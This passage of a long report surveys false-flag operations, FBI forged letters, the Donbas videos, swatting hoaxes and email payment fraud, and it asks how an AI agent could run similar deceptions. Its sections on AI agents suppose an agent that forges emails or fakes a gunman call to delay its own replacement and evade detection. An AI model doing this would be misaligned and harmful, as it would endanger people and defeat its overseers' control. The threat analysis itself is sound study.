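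In another proposal, a fighter pilot would radio that Cuban jets had hit him, then secretly land at a base while a boat scattered aircraft parts in the sea. The other pilots in his formation would go home and describe what they had heard. The Joint Chiefs wrote that these pilots "would have a true story as far as they knew".

This form of false corroboration is particularly effective because the witnesses are separate people who are all telling the truth. An investigator who questioned them one by one would find no contradictions or signs of lying. Their accounts would still count as one report in the earlier calculation, because the same planner arranged what they all heard. The investigator would learn more from evidence outside the planner's control, such as a foreign country's radar records.

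According to the introduction to an online copy, *Operation Northwoods* (2007), President Kennedy refused to carry out the plan. The public learned of it about 35 years after the Joint Chiefs signed it. The refusal was possible because the Joint Chiefs' civilian superiors knew they were reading a proposal. They had to decide whether to fake a Cuban shootdown of an airliner, without having to work out whether a real one had happened.

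### The FBI's forged letters

In December 1968, the FBI's Chicago office learned that the Black Panther Party was seeking the support of the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang, and that the gang's leader, Jeff Fort, was resisting. The office proposed sending Fort an anonymous letter, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved it on 30 January 1969. The writer posed as "A black brother you don't know" and warned Fort that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you". The Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, published in 1976 as part of a US Senate investigation, reproduces the letter and reports that the Chicago office hoped it would lead Fort to take reprisals against the Panthers' leaders.

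The office also considered sending the Panthers a similar letter about a Ranger plot, but decided against it because it thought the Panthers were less prone to violence. It chose Fort because he seemed easier to persuade. Fort wasn't a legitimate actor in the way that a police force is, but a deceiver could also choose whichever police force or bank seemed easiest to persuade.

The Church Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes. The two groups were already hostile, so any later violence might well have happened without it. A Ranger had reportedly shot a Panther in December, and Fort then had about 100 of his men display their guns to visiting Panther leaders.

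In San Diego, the FBI mailed insulting cartoons that appeared to come from a rival Black nationalist group. The local office asked to send more of them on the day it learned that a Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge over two killings. The head of the office later boasted that the cartoons had caused a confrontation between the groups. The Church Committee could not directly link any particular FBI effort to any particular act of violence. The FBI's claims of success are poor evidence, because field offices were reporting to the headquarters that had asked them for "hard-hitting" ideas.

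The evidence is better for a letter that reached Eldridge Cleaver, a Panther leader living in Algeria, in 1970. It claimed that party leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver thought Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, had written it, and he expelled three of the party's international representatives because of it. The FBI then prepared a second letter, in Matthews's name, to the party's chief of staff in California, accusing Cleaver of having "tripped out". It told its man in Paris to post the letter when Matthews was passing through the city.

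By early May, party members had compared the two letters and Matthews had discussed them with colleagues. Asking the supposed author was a sound check through an independent channel, but Cleaver had already expelled the three representatives. The check also failed to identify the forger. Some members suspected the CIA or the FBI, but suspicion came to focus on Panthers in Europe. The FBI had wanted party members to distrust each other, and the discovery of the forgery seems to have helped.

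### Donbas, February 2022

On 18 February 2022, the leaders of two Russian-backed separatist regions in eastern Ukraine posted videos telling women, children and the elderly to evacuate to Russia. The Donetsk leader, Denis Pushilin, claimed that Ukraine was about to invade. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that, according to data from the messaging app Telegram, both leaders had recorded their videos two days earlier. Axios' *Metadata shows pro-Russian separatists filmed evacuation video days earlier* (2022) confirmed this the same day. Meduza's *Metadata reveals that DNR and LNR leaders recorded evacuation announcements* (2022) notes that Pushilin says "today, February 18" in his video. He recorded it the day before the heaviest shelling in the area since 2015 began.

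The separatists also released footage of what they called a Ukrainian attempt to blow up a chlorine facility on 18 February. The file's creation date was 8 February, according to Business Insider's *Russian media awash with seemingly faked videos*, and a project folder was dated 4 February. The makers had taken the sounds of gunfire and explosions from a recording of a 2010 Finnish military exercise, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

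Other scenes contained physical mistakes. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the wreck from a supposed car bombing had a number plate seen earlier on a newer vehicle. The Jackson School of International Studies describes a staged roadside bombing in which the driver's skull had a neat square cut in it. Medical experts said the cut was consistent with an autopsy.

American officials had been warning for days that Russia would invent a reason to invade, so sceptical viewers knew what to look for. Russia invaded on 24 February anyway. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, told the Taipei Times that foreign audiences mostly saw through such material, but that Russian viewers, especially older ones, tended to believe it. This was his impression, not a survey finding, but it fits the pattern of a government that has already decided to act and is giving its own public an excuse.

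The evacuation order presented people in the separatist regions with a false emergency. The authorities said more than 700,000 of them would leave. Residents were unlikely to check the metadata before deciding whether to board a bus that afternoon.

### When the truth came out

The table compares the seven cases. "In time" means before the people whom the deceiver wanted to influence had acted.

| Case | What the deceiver forged | Who was supposed to act | Time to exposure | What exposed it | In time? |
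|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | Chinese sabotage of a railway | Japanese troops, then the government in Tokyo | Early suspicion; inquiry report after a year; full details after 1945 | Lytton inquiry, later testimony and memoirs | No |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | Polish raid on a radio station | The German public and foreign governments | Doubts at once; proof after six years | Affidavit by the raid's leader | Foreign doubts came in time, but did not stop the invasion |
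| Mainila, 1939 | Finnish shelling | The Soviet public and army | Days; Soviet records decades later | Positions of Finnish guns, observers' reports | Yes, but the invasion went ahead |
| Lavon affair, 1954 | Bombings by Egyptian radicals | Britain and the United States | About three weeks | A bomb that ignited early, a police search | Yes |
| Northwoods, 1962 | Cuban attacks (proposed only) | The American public and the United Nations | About 35 years | Declassified memorandum | Superiors had already refused |
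| FBI letter to Fort, 1969 | Warning of a murder plot | The Blackstone Rangers | About seven years | FBI files, Senate inquiry | No, but nobody has shown that it caused violence |
| Donbas, 2022 | Ukrainian attacks, an urgent evacuation | Local residents and the Russian public | Hours to days | File dates, reused sound, physical mistakes | Before the invasion, but did not stop it |

Quick exposure did not prevent the invasions of Finland or Ukraine, but it ended the bombings in Egypt, where the planners needed the British to believe the story. Checking a claim quickly is therefore most useful when the person receiving it would not want to act on a false one. The guard company was in that position, because it did not want to lock out its client's technicians.

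### The operations nobody knows about

A staged attack that nobody exposed would not appear in the table, because historians would have recorded it as real. This selection effect makes deceivers look clumsier than they are. Suppose that governments staged 100 incidents, 40 carelessly and 60 carefully, and that investigators exposed 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. The record would contain 36 careless operations and 6 careful ones, so 86% of known operations would be careless, compared with 40% of all operations.

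The effect probably also exaggerates the share of excuses. A government that will invade regardless of what anyone thinks has little reason to make its story convincing, as Hitler told his commanders. But a deceiver who must change a reluctant government's mind has good reason to be careful, and careful operations are harder to find. So the lack of clear successes in the table doesn't show that successes are rare.

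Some failures are missing too. If Fort had thrown the letter away and the FBI had destroyed its copy, nobody would know it had existed. Because some successes and some failures are missing, we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

The evidence that survives also depends on whether a government was defeated or unusually open. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had captured German documents and a prisoner willing to testify, and the Church Committee had the FBI's internal memoranda. Investigators rarely get such access to a government that wins its war and keeps its archives closed.

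### What would be different for an AI agent

An AI agent with ordinary tools could not have blown up a railway, shelled a village or left a body at a radio station. The FBI's letters and the evacuation videos are closer to what it could do, because they required only words, images and a way to send them. The letter to Cleaver is the clearest example of a forgery that changed a decision. He received it while living abroad, away from the rivals accused in it.

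Accomplices helped expose several of the older plots. Naujocks signed his affidavit, and a search of Natanson's flat led the police to the rest of his group. An agent that wrote and sent everything itself would have no accomplices to confess or get caught. But the people it deceived could still tell an investigator what they had received, and the guards could produce the email.

Forgery would also be easier for an AI agent. MuckRock describes an FBI plan to expel Black Panther members with forged letters, which the bureau abandoned because it had run out of stationery. An AI agent with access to a company's mailbox would already have the company's letterhead. It could also check for mistakes, such as a wrong file date, before sending anything, so investigators shouldn't count on finding errors like those in the Donbas videos.

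On the other hand, an agent may leave more records than the plotters at Mukden did. It might remove the creation date from a video, but it usually can't change the timestamps an email provider keeps on its own servers. If its operator logs its actions and written reasoning, those logs might reveal its purpose as plainly as the FBI's memoranda revealed Hoover's. But the logs would prevent harm only if someone read them soon enough, and the memoranda about Fort took seven years to reach the public.

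An agent also lacks the power to keep investigators away. Germany and the Soviet Union could refuse a neutral inquiry because they controlled the territory. The agent in the server-room example couldn't stop the duty manager from ringing the facilities director.

The agent might therefore do better with someone who already wants to act and needs only an excuse. If the guard company had been in a dispute with the technicians' employer, its duty manager might have welcomed the email and chosen not to ring to check it. Telling him to verify requests would not help much, so someone without a stake in the dispute would have to approve the lockout, just as Northwoods needed approval from people outside the Joint Chiefs.

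## Swatting and other invented emergencies

Swatting means making a hoax emergency report to send armed police to a chosen place. The name comes from the special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams of American police forces. Hitler had already decided to invade Poland and needed only an excuse, whereas police officers answering an emergency call have not already decided to use force. Few of them want to point a gun at someone who has done nothing, but hoax callers persuade them to do it.

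People carried out all the hoaxes described here, though some used AI to make a voice or a picture. The hoaxes are closer to what an AI agent could do than most of the staged attacks of the 1930s are, because a hoax caller needs only a phone line and a story.

### From a phone call to an armed response

When someone in the United States dials 911, the phone network sends the call to the dispatch centre for the caller's area. A call-taker asks where the emergency is, what is happening and whether anyone has a weapon. A dispatcher then radios the nearest officers, often while the caller is still talking. The officers hear only a short summary of the call. When they arrive, they look for the reported attacker, and more officers join them if the report is serious enough. If the reported attack is at a university, the university also sends an alert telling students to run or hide.

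The call-taker is the first person who can question the story. One warning sign is that the caller reports a shooting on an ordinary police number instead of 911, because the caller may be far outside the area that the 911 centre covers. A frightened student might well have the campus police's number saved, though, so Don Beeler, whose company sells technology for stopping swatting, goes too far when he calls this sign "a dead giveaway" in *Waves of fake threats to colleges put students on edge*, an Associated Press report by Hollingsworth and Demillo (2025). Hoax callers may also mispronounce local names or be unable to say where they are.

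Officers can notice problems with a call when they arrive, but by then the call has already drawn a police response. *False alarms, real fear* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that officers who responded to a call at the University of West Georgia in August 2025 found students walking about calmly and realized that the library had closed hours before the call.

A dispatcher's doubt about a call is useful only if it reaches the officers and changes what they do. Four days before the West Georgia call, a dispatcher in Kansas took a report of a gunman in the library at Kansas State University. The caller had used a non-emergency line and got the university's name wrong, and a police major later said that the gunfire in the background "sounded like it was from a TV". The dispatcher asked the caller why he couldn't see the gunman when the shots sounded so close, and why nobody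 else was calling. Officers went to the library anyway, but Hollingsworth and Demillo report that dispatchers kept telling them it might be a hoax. The warnings did not delay the officers, and they arrived knowing that there might be no gunman.

### Wichita and Tucson

In December 2017, two men playing *Call of Duty* online argued over a $1.50 bet. One of them asked Tyler Barriss, a hoax caller in Los Angeles, to swat the other, who had given an old address in Wichita, Kansas. Barriss reached Wichita dispatchers through City Hall, not 911, and told them that he had shot his father and was holding other family members at gunpoint.

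Officers surrounded the house. Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who lived there and had nothing to do with the game, opened the front door. Finch was unarmed, but an officer thought he was reaching for a gun and shot him dead within seconds. A judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison in 2019, and prosecutors did not charge the officer.

Unlike the police in Wichita, sheriff's deputies in Tucson, Arizona, may have had reason to expect a hoax at the address they were given. KGUN 9's *Tucson man files claim alleging deputies ignored swatting warnings* describes a legal claim by Axeel Melendez, who says he called 911 on 8 April 2026 because hackers were threatening to report that he had a bomb unless he paid them. Dispatchers and a deputy allegedly promised to contact him if a suspicious report came in. Less than 48 hours later, someone reported that a father had shot a child in Melendez's home.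 The call came through the city's 311 line from an invalid out-of-state number, and a deputy allegedly warned over the radio that it could be swatting.

Deputies broke Melendez's bedroom window and entered the house. Melendez thought they were intruders and picked up his family's handgun. The deputies shot him, leaving him paralysed from the chest down. The claim is a first step towards a lawsuit, and its allegations remain unproven. If the allegations are true, the deputies had much more reason for doubt than the dispatcher in Kansas did, but they still entered.

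The false story also outlasted the response. More than two months after the shooting, Police1, which many police officers read, reported in *BWC* (2026) that the man had made the call himself and then waited with a gun. Nine days later, Salkowski (2026), in *Tucson swatting target paralyzed in 'reckless' deputy shooting*, described him as the hoaxers' target.

### Hundreds of calls from one teenager

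Alan Filion, a teenager in Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. He threatened schools, religious institutions and government officials across the country. Investigators connected him to an online account called Torswats, which sold hoaxes and used a computer-generated voice in many of them. A synthetic voice hides the caller's voice and nervousness, and lets one person reuse the same script.

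In May 2023, Filion called the police in Florida, said he was about to commit a mass shooting at a mosque and played the sound of gunfire. About 30 officers responded. Brad Dennis, a private investigator who had been following the Torswats account, passed what he learned to the FBI, which used records from online services to connect the account to Filion. Police arrested him in January 2024, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

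Filion's case shows that a synthetic voice was already good enough in 2023 to bring armed police to a building. It doesn't show how much the voice helped, because Barriss and many others have done the same with their own voices. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) reports that swatters are increasingly using synthetic voices and sound effects. The University of Washington Police's *False alarm* notes that some of the threat calls to schools were computer-generated.

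### The university hoaxes of August 2025

At about 12:30 on 21 August 2025, a caller told dispatchers in Tennessee that a man with a rifle had shot four people near the library at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. The dispatchers heard what sounded like gunshots. The university texted students to "Run. Hide. Fight." *A wave of active shooter hoaxes at universities brings panic and turmoil* reports, citing the city's police chief, that more than 100 officers came. Some sprinted into buildings. The officers found nothing, and the university gave the all-clear at 1:51.

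Less than three hours later, callers described a similar attack at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. New students were attending a Mass, and some ran. An officer with a drawn pistol walked into the law school and asked people whether they had heard gunshots. Police came from nearly every municipality in the region.

Over the next four days, callers used much the same script against other universities. They usually described a gunman in the library and often played gunfire in the background, and some called non-emergency lines. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* counts at least 10 targets between 21 and 25 August. The repetition made the later hoaxes easier to recognize, but only for people who knew about the earlier ones. The center's analysts sometimes watched the calls as they happened and warned the police. With their help,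 an entertainment company that was also targeted avoided evacuating its venues.

A call-taker who hears only one call has much less information to judge it by. In a seven-minute call about a library in Atlanta on 29 August, a breathless young man gave his name as Jacob Lander and said he was hiding. "Just stay quiet for me, OK, Jacob?" the operator told him. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that Georgia State University had no student of that name and that the library he described belonged to a different campus. An AI agent with a browser would be less likely to make either mistake.

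The Center for Internet Security's analysts concluded with high confidence that a group called Purgatory was very likely responsible for the calls to the 10 universities. Purgatory belonged to the Com, a loose online network involved in swatting, cybercrime and child sexual exploitation. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, another nonprofit, also blamed Purgatory. In a screenshot described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a member linked to live coverage of the Villanova response and wrote "WE DID THIS ONE LIVE BOYS".

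These two attributions are not fully independent, because both organizations relied partly on what members of the group had posted. People who sell hoaxes also have a reason to claim credit for hoaxes they didn't carry out. But the nonprofits also captured over two hours of livestreamed calls, in which the caller's friends laugh in the background.

The evidence that Purgatory used AI is weaker. A New York Post article of 7 September 2025, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital as *'Swatting' spree at US universities* (2025), reported that the group used AI to imitate gunfire and screaming. John Cohen of the Center for Internet Security also told the newspaper that the group used AI for the gunfire. But the centre's own account of the calls mentions gunshot sounds but not how the callers made them, and a recording from a television programme would also have worked.

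### Why one call may mean a hoax

Former police chief Brian Higgins told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 911 typically receives many calls in a real emergency, while hoaxers often make just one. He called this "a big tipoff". Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* also reports that officers know this. A real shooting in a busy library would likely prompt many calls, since dozens of people would hear the shots and most would have phones.

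Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody else will call within two minutes of a real shooting, but only a 5% chance after a hoax. If the dispatcher initially thinks the report is as likely to be true as false, two minutes without another call lower the probability of a shooting to 5%. With the earlier figures for a reported shooting, the longest check worth making before sending officers then rises from about 11 seconds to nearly three and a half minutes. But the dispatcher has to wait two minutes to learn that nobody else has called, so a split response is still better.

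A hoaxer can weaken the cue by calling more than once. Newsday (2025) published an Associated Press report that most of the August hoaxes involved several calls. If a hoax brings a second call 60% of the time instead of 5%, a second call raises the probability of a shooting only from 50% to about 61%. If no second call comes, the probability still falls to about 11%. Call-takers can therefore rely more on the absence of a second call than on its arrival.

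Just before 12:30 on 25 August, a caller told University of Arkansas police that there was a man with a gun in Mullins Library, and towards the end of the call the dispatcher heard gunfire. Matt Mills, the assistant police chief, told the New York Post that over the next couple of hours his department received 38 calls to 911 and more than 300 on its non-emergency lines. Some callers thought they had seen the attacker or heard shots. Officers searched seven buildings, with help from at least 15 agencies, before deciding that the report was a hoax.

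Some news coverage changed what the figures meant. IBTimes UK's *Is A Serial Prankster On The Loose?* reported that the university evacuated "after 346 false calls of a gunman". That total is close to the sum of Mills's two figures, but in his account one hoax call came first, and the hundreds of others came "from varying parties" during the response. Counting them all as hoaxes wrongly includes calls from frightened students and staff.

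Mills didn't explain what these people had seen or heard. A student might have mistaken an armed officer for the attacker, or a slammed door for a shot. The callers were separate people who apparently believed what they were saying, much like the pilots in the Northwoods plan. But the Arkansas hoaxer didn't have to arrange what the witnesses heard, because the university alerted them.

Once an alert has gone out, a dispatcher can learn almost nothing from the number of calls. If other people call in 99% of real shootings and 95% of hoaxes, their calls raise the probability of a real shooting only from 50% to 51%. An institution that warns everyone and then waits for confirmation may therefore mistake calls prompted by its own warning for independent evidence. Calls that arrived before the alert are much better evidence. Among later calls, the most useful give details that someone can check,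 such as which room a wounded person is in. Mills did not say how many of the 338 calls came before the alert.

### Arrests and counts

Prosecutors charged three young men from Virginia, Maryland and Ohio who formed "the backbone" of the group Purgatory, according to WHYY's *'Purgatory is on the roll again'*. Their targets in 2023 and 2024 included a high school, a casino and an airport. All three pleaded guilty, but by August 2025 other people were making calls in the group's name.

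On 30 April 2026, eight months after the university hoaxes, federal prosecutors announced charges against a juvenile who identified as a member of Purgatory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"* says the defendant chose the targets at random. Clifton's (2026) *Suspect charged for swatting incident at Norlin Library in August 2025* connects the case to the hoax at the University of Colorado Boulder. The charges have not been proven.

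Random targets don't fit well with some of the larger claims about the group. Cohen told the New York Post that foreign intelligence services and terrorist organizations often hire groups like Purgatory, but that it wasn't yet clear who had placed or paid for these calls. A leader of the group claimed it had made $100,000 since the hoaxes began. At $95 for a school, the highest price in the Post's article, that would have required more than 1,000 paid hoaxes within weeks. The centre says Purgatory has been inactive since late 2025, although some of its members have joined other groups in similar hoaxes.

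Other cases show how much the time to an arrest can vary. KGUN 9's *Cochise County teen in custody, suspected of swatting calls in Louisiana* (2026) reports the arrest of an Arizona teenager in September 2026 over two calls made the month before. In July, a British court sentenced Callum Dare, a 26-year-old Welshman, seven years after the FBI alerted police in South Wales. According to SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026), Dare encouraged others to make the calls, partly by sharing montages of the emergency services responding to earlier hoaxes, but didn't make them himself.

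The hoaxes continued through autumn 2026. IBTimes UK's *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (2026) reports that four districts received threats or had related disruptions on the same day in October, and that the authorities classified two of the incidents as swatting. On 12 November, police in Georgia arrested a local man over a bomb threat that emptied Gainesville High School. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why police say a Flowery Branch man called in a threat* (2026) says the threat came through 911, so a dispatcher watching for calls on non-emergency numbers would not have noticed anything odd.

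Nobody knows how common swatting is. The FBI has collected reports since 2023, but police forces submit them voluntarily, so a rise in the total could mean more hoaxes or more forces taking part. For American schools, the Educator's School Safety Network counted 446 false reports of active shooters in 2022–23, while a researcher cited by Sottile documented 731 swatting calls to schools and universities during 2023. These figures cover different periods and different kinds of hoax, so they can't be compared directly.

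Even counts for the same school year differ. The K-12 School Shooting Database recorded nearly 350 swatting calls to schools in 2023–24, but Florence (2026), in *Federal Swatting Guidance Says Treat Every Threat as Credible*, cites 158 incidents, a figure from the education site K-12 Dive. From 446 the year before, the first count would be a fall of about 22% and the second a fall of 65%. One hoaxer may call the same school several times, which could explain part of the gap between calls and incidents. K-12 Dive's figure for 2024–25 is lower still, at 124, but it would not include the university hoaxes, which began after that school year ended and did not target K-12 schools.

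Florence reports that two US government departments issued guidance on 25 September 2026 telling schools and colleges to treat every threat as credible when they receive it. Schools and colleges that follow it will go through many unnecessary lockdowns to avoid ignoring a real attack. Mya Norman, who teaches chemistry at Arkansas and hid under her desk during the hoax there, compared the danger of repeated false alarms to living in tornado country, where people hear a warning and go outside to look.

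### Pictures of emergencies

In October 2025, young people began sending their parents AI-generated pictures of a homeless man inside the family home and filming the reactions for TikTok. Some parents called the police. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* collects press reports from the United States and Britain, including one about an emergency response in Poole, England.

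These parents believed what they reported, so a call-taker trained to notice a liar's hesitations would have heard none, and the calls would have come from real local numbers. The prank's weakness was that it ended when the prankster admitted it or officers searched the house. The OECD's record doesn't give the times, so it's not clear whether the police usually learned the truth before they reached the door. Some officers may have entered homes expecting to find an intruder, which is dangerous for anyone inside.

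Shortly before midnight on 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. An image, apparently made with AI, then spread on social media. It appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the image at about half past midnight and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. The bridge was fine and the line reopened at about 2 a.m., but the hoax had delayed 32 trains.

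The real earthquake made the image far more believable. A delay in the middle of the night does so little harm that Network Rail would have been right to stop the trains even if its staff doubted the image. A deceiver who waits for a real event can use it as corroboration and needs to forge only one picture. An AI agent could do the same by monitoring the news, without a person having to watch for a suitable event.

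### How long the hoaxes lasted

| Case | What responders had done before they knew | Time until they knew | What exposed the hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichita, 2017 | Shot a man dead | Within a day | No victims or hostages at the house |
| Chattanooga, 2025 | Sent more than 100 officers to a campus | About 80 minutes | Search of the buildings |
| Arkansas, 2025 | Searched seven buildings | Probably a couple of hours | Search of the buildings |
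| Kansas State, 2025 | Sent officers to a library | Suspicion during the call | The caller's mistakes |
| Lancaster, 2025 | Stopped trains over a bridge | About 90 minutes | Inspection of the bridge |

These hoaxes were easy to expose because the callers and image-makers described something visible in a particular place, and people could go there and see that it was false. But going there was also the response the hoaxer wanted, so the police can usually expose a false emergency within hours and still be too late to prevent the harm. A camera in the library would let someone check the story without sending anybody.

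News reports probably make hoaxes seem harder to catch in advance than they are, because reporters rarely have anything to write about when a call-taker recognizes a hoax and sends nobody. For example, the University of Washington's police give a couple of lines on a safety page to a threat that staff quickly found to be false. Estimating fairly how often call-takers are fooled would require records of these calls too, which existing counts seldom include.

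A hoax may only need to work for an hour to be useful to an AI agent. If the agent in the server-room example had reported a gunman in the building, the police would have evacuated everyone, including the technicians in the server room. The police would probably have discovered the hoax by the afternoon, but the technicians would already have missed their planned time for replacing the machines. This would only have delayed the agent's replacement, unless the agent could use the interruption to do something harder to reverse.

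Catching an agent might also be harder than catching Filion or Purgatory. Filion advertised his hoaxes, and members of Purgatory broadcast theirs to friends, which let analysts warn the police during some of the calls. An agent trying to get a building evacuated would have no reason to publicize its call. The police would have to rely on the call itself, the scene and whatever records the agent's operator and phone company had kept.

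## Payment fraud and other forged orders

Payment fraud by email, also called business email compromise, can go unnoticed for much longer than a hoax emergency call. A dispatcher who doubts a report of a gunman can send someone to check, but an accounts clerk who receives an email about a supplier's new bank account has no scene to inspect, and the email may resemble hundreds of genuine ones. This fraud is also close to the everyday work of many AI agents, which may already read a company's email and prepare its payments.

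### One fraud from start to finish

In autumn 2023, Arlington, Massachusetts, was rebuilding its high school. StateScoop's *Massachusetts town loses $445,000 in email scam* describes how criminals received money meant for one of the project's vendors.

The criminals began by learning who paid whom. They took over some town employees' email accounts and read the correspondence, which in September included genuine messages from the vendor about problems with processing payments. A victim can see very little at this stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat* explains that intruders often add mailbox rules that delete security alerts or move them to folders hardly anyone opens. To notice, the mailbox's owner would have to open the settings and question a rule with a nonsensical name. Other fraudsters leave the victim no trace to find, because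 they get the names of executives and suppliers from public sources instead of a mailbox.

The criminals then posed as the vendor, writing from a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) that looked genuine. An employee who compared the address letter by letter with the one in an older message could have spotted the difference. If the criminals had hijacked the vendor's account, the addresses would have matched, and the comparison would have falsely reassured the employee.

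They had also waited for the right moment. The town owed the vendor money, and the two sides were already discussing how to pay it, so the staff expected an email on the subject. The real debt made the forged email more believable, as the real earthquake in Lancashire made the fake picture of a damaged bridge more believable.

The email asked the town to pay by electronic transfer instead of by cheque. This request was the one thing the criminals couldn't disguise, because the money had to reach an account they controlled. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General advises public bodies to confirm any new bank details by calling a number that did not come from the email or invoice, which is an independent-channel check.

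Many fraudsters end by pressing for speed and secrecy. The Inspector General's warning signs include an order to act immediately from a chief executive who is unavailable to discuss it. Secrecy keeps the employee from mentioning the order to a colleague who might recognize the fraud. Any reader of the message can see both signs, but they don't prove fraud, because honest executives are sometimes in a hurry and some deals are confidential. Arlington's criminals may not have needed to add either, since an overdue bill is already urgent.

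The town made four monthly payments, from October to January, totalling $445,945.73. It learned of the fraud in February, when the vendor reported that it had not received the money. An unpaid supplier will nearly always complain eventually, but the fraud may continue until then. The town's bank recovered only $3,308, less than 1% of the loss (StateScoop incorrectly gives 6%). Investigators also found failed attempts to intercept another $5 million.

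### Forging the whole conversation

Some fraudsters now invent the debt as well, which saves them from watching a mailbox for weeks. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails, each asking a company's accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. Each email appeared to come from an executive of the recipient's company, often the chief executive, who approved "the invoice below". Under the signature was an invoice, made out to the company, for a year's subscription to the software company ServiceNow. Below that was a short exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase.

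A clerk who read the whole email would have found an approval, a bill and a conversation that all agreed. This corroboration was false, because one author wrote all three.

The forgery had flaws. The supposedly forwarded messages lacked the technical details that real ones carry, the sender's name didn't match the address, and one subject line contained the words "ACH Parment" (ACH is an American system for bank transfers). The story was also inconsistent, because the executive asked ServiceNow in the exchange to send the invoice straight to the clerk without copying him in, but the invoice arrived from him. Even without noticing these flaws, a clerk could have checked the invoice by asking whether anyone had ordered the subscription.

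Microsoft found signs that the senders had used AI to build the email template, such as long explanatory comments in its code, but says these don't show how much of the content AI produced. An AI model could easily have fixed the misspelling and the contradiction. It would have had more trouble producing a purchase order that appeared in the recipient's records, unless it had access to them.

Fraud on this scale can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores the emails. If one email in 100,000 had led to a payment, the senders would have collected about $500,000. Earlier in the year, Microsoft (2026) recorded an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. Until recently, a fraudster had to choose between sending many crude messages and studying one victim closely, as the one who targeted Arlington did. With an AI agent that can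 read thousands of stolen mailboxes and wait for a real bill in each, a fraudster could study many victims that closely.

### Losses, and how many involve AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which compiles complaints from the public about internet crime, counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion. In 2024, there were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses. The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more in total.

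In *Business Email Compromise* (2024), the FBI gave an older and larger figure of $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses between October 2013 and December 2023. This figure measures something different because it includes money that fraudsters tried and failed to steal, and it draws on banks' filings as well as victims' complaints.

The 2025 report links AI to only 135 of the complaints (about 0.5%) and $30.3 million of the losses (about 1%). Both shares are probably far too low, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only when it mentions AI. A clerk who has paid a forged invoice knows the email was false but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A victim is more likely to mention AI after a fake video call, especially if the police have since explained how it was done. The FBI acknowledges this problem for investment scams, saying many victims don't realize how much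 AI may be involved.

If AI had helped to write the messages in one case in ten, it would have played a part in nearly 2,500 cases, about 18 times the number recorded. Even an accurate count would not show how much money victims lost because of AI, since many would also have paid if a person had written the message. The average loss in the complaints that mention AI was about $224,000, nearly twice the overall average. This could mean that AI makes the fraud more lucrative, but with so few complaints, one or two very large thefts could account for the difference.

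The figures have no category for invoices that an AI agent forged on its own initiative, and a victim filling in the form would have no way of knowing whether that had happened.

One of the FBI's cases suggests how an agent without a bank account might still receive money. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase and received wiring instructions that seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the sale. The buyer sent more than $1.3 million. The account that received it belonged to another victim, who had been told in a separate scam to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The two victims had probably never heard of each other, and each moved the money in good faith because they believed a different story.

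### A company with the right name

The best-known theft of this kind happened long before language models could write a convincing email. Google and Facebook bought servers from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas collected $23 million from Google and $99 million from Facebook by posing as Quanta, according to CyberScoop.

He registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the two technology companies then received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff, instructing them to pay what their companies owed into those accounts. The debts were for real goods, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The employees were paying the right amount to a company with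 the right name, so even a bank that compared the name on the payment with the name on the account might have found a match.

To explain such large sums, Rimasauskas arranged for the banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters with false signatures and imitation company stamps. Anyone at a bank who relied on these papers was checking his story against evidence he had supplied. He would have had less control over a call from the bank to Google or Facebook, though an employee there who had already been fooled might have confirmed the payment.

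The visible change was that a manufacturer that had always sold its hardware from Asia was now apparently asking for tens of millions of dollars to be sent to banks in Latvia and Cyprus. A large company's suppliers often change banks, and can have good reasons to, but this change was unusual enough to justify a phone call to someone at Quanta whom the buyers already knew. Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, and in December 2019 an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

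### Two calls from the boss

The finance employee in Hong Kong who paid out about $25 million after a video call in January 2024 worked for Arup, a British engineering firm. He was at first suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, sent in the name of the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reports that he set his doubts aside after he joined the call and saw people he took for colleagues.

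Earlier victims in Hong Kong had faced a single impostor on a video call. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* quotes a police officer as saying that this time "everyone you see is fake". The employee may have felt that the call confirmed the message, but it was not an independent check, because the fraudsters had sent him the invitation.

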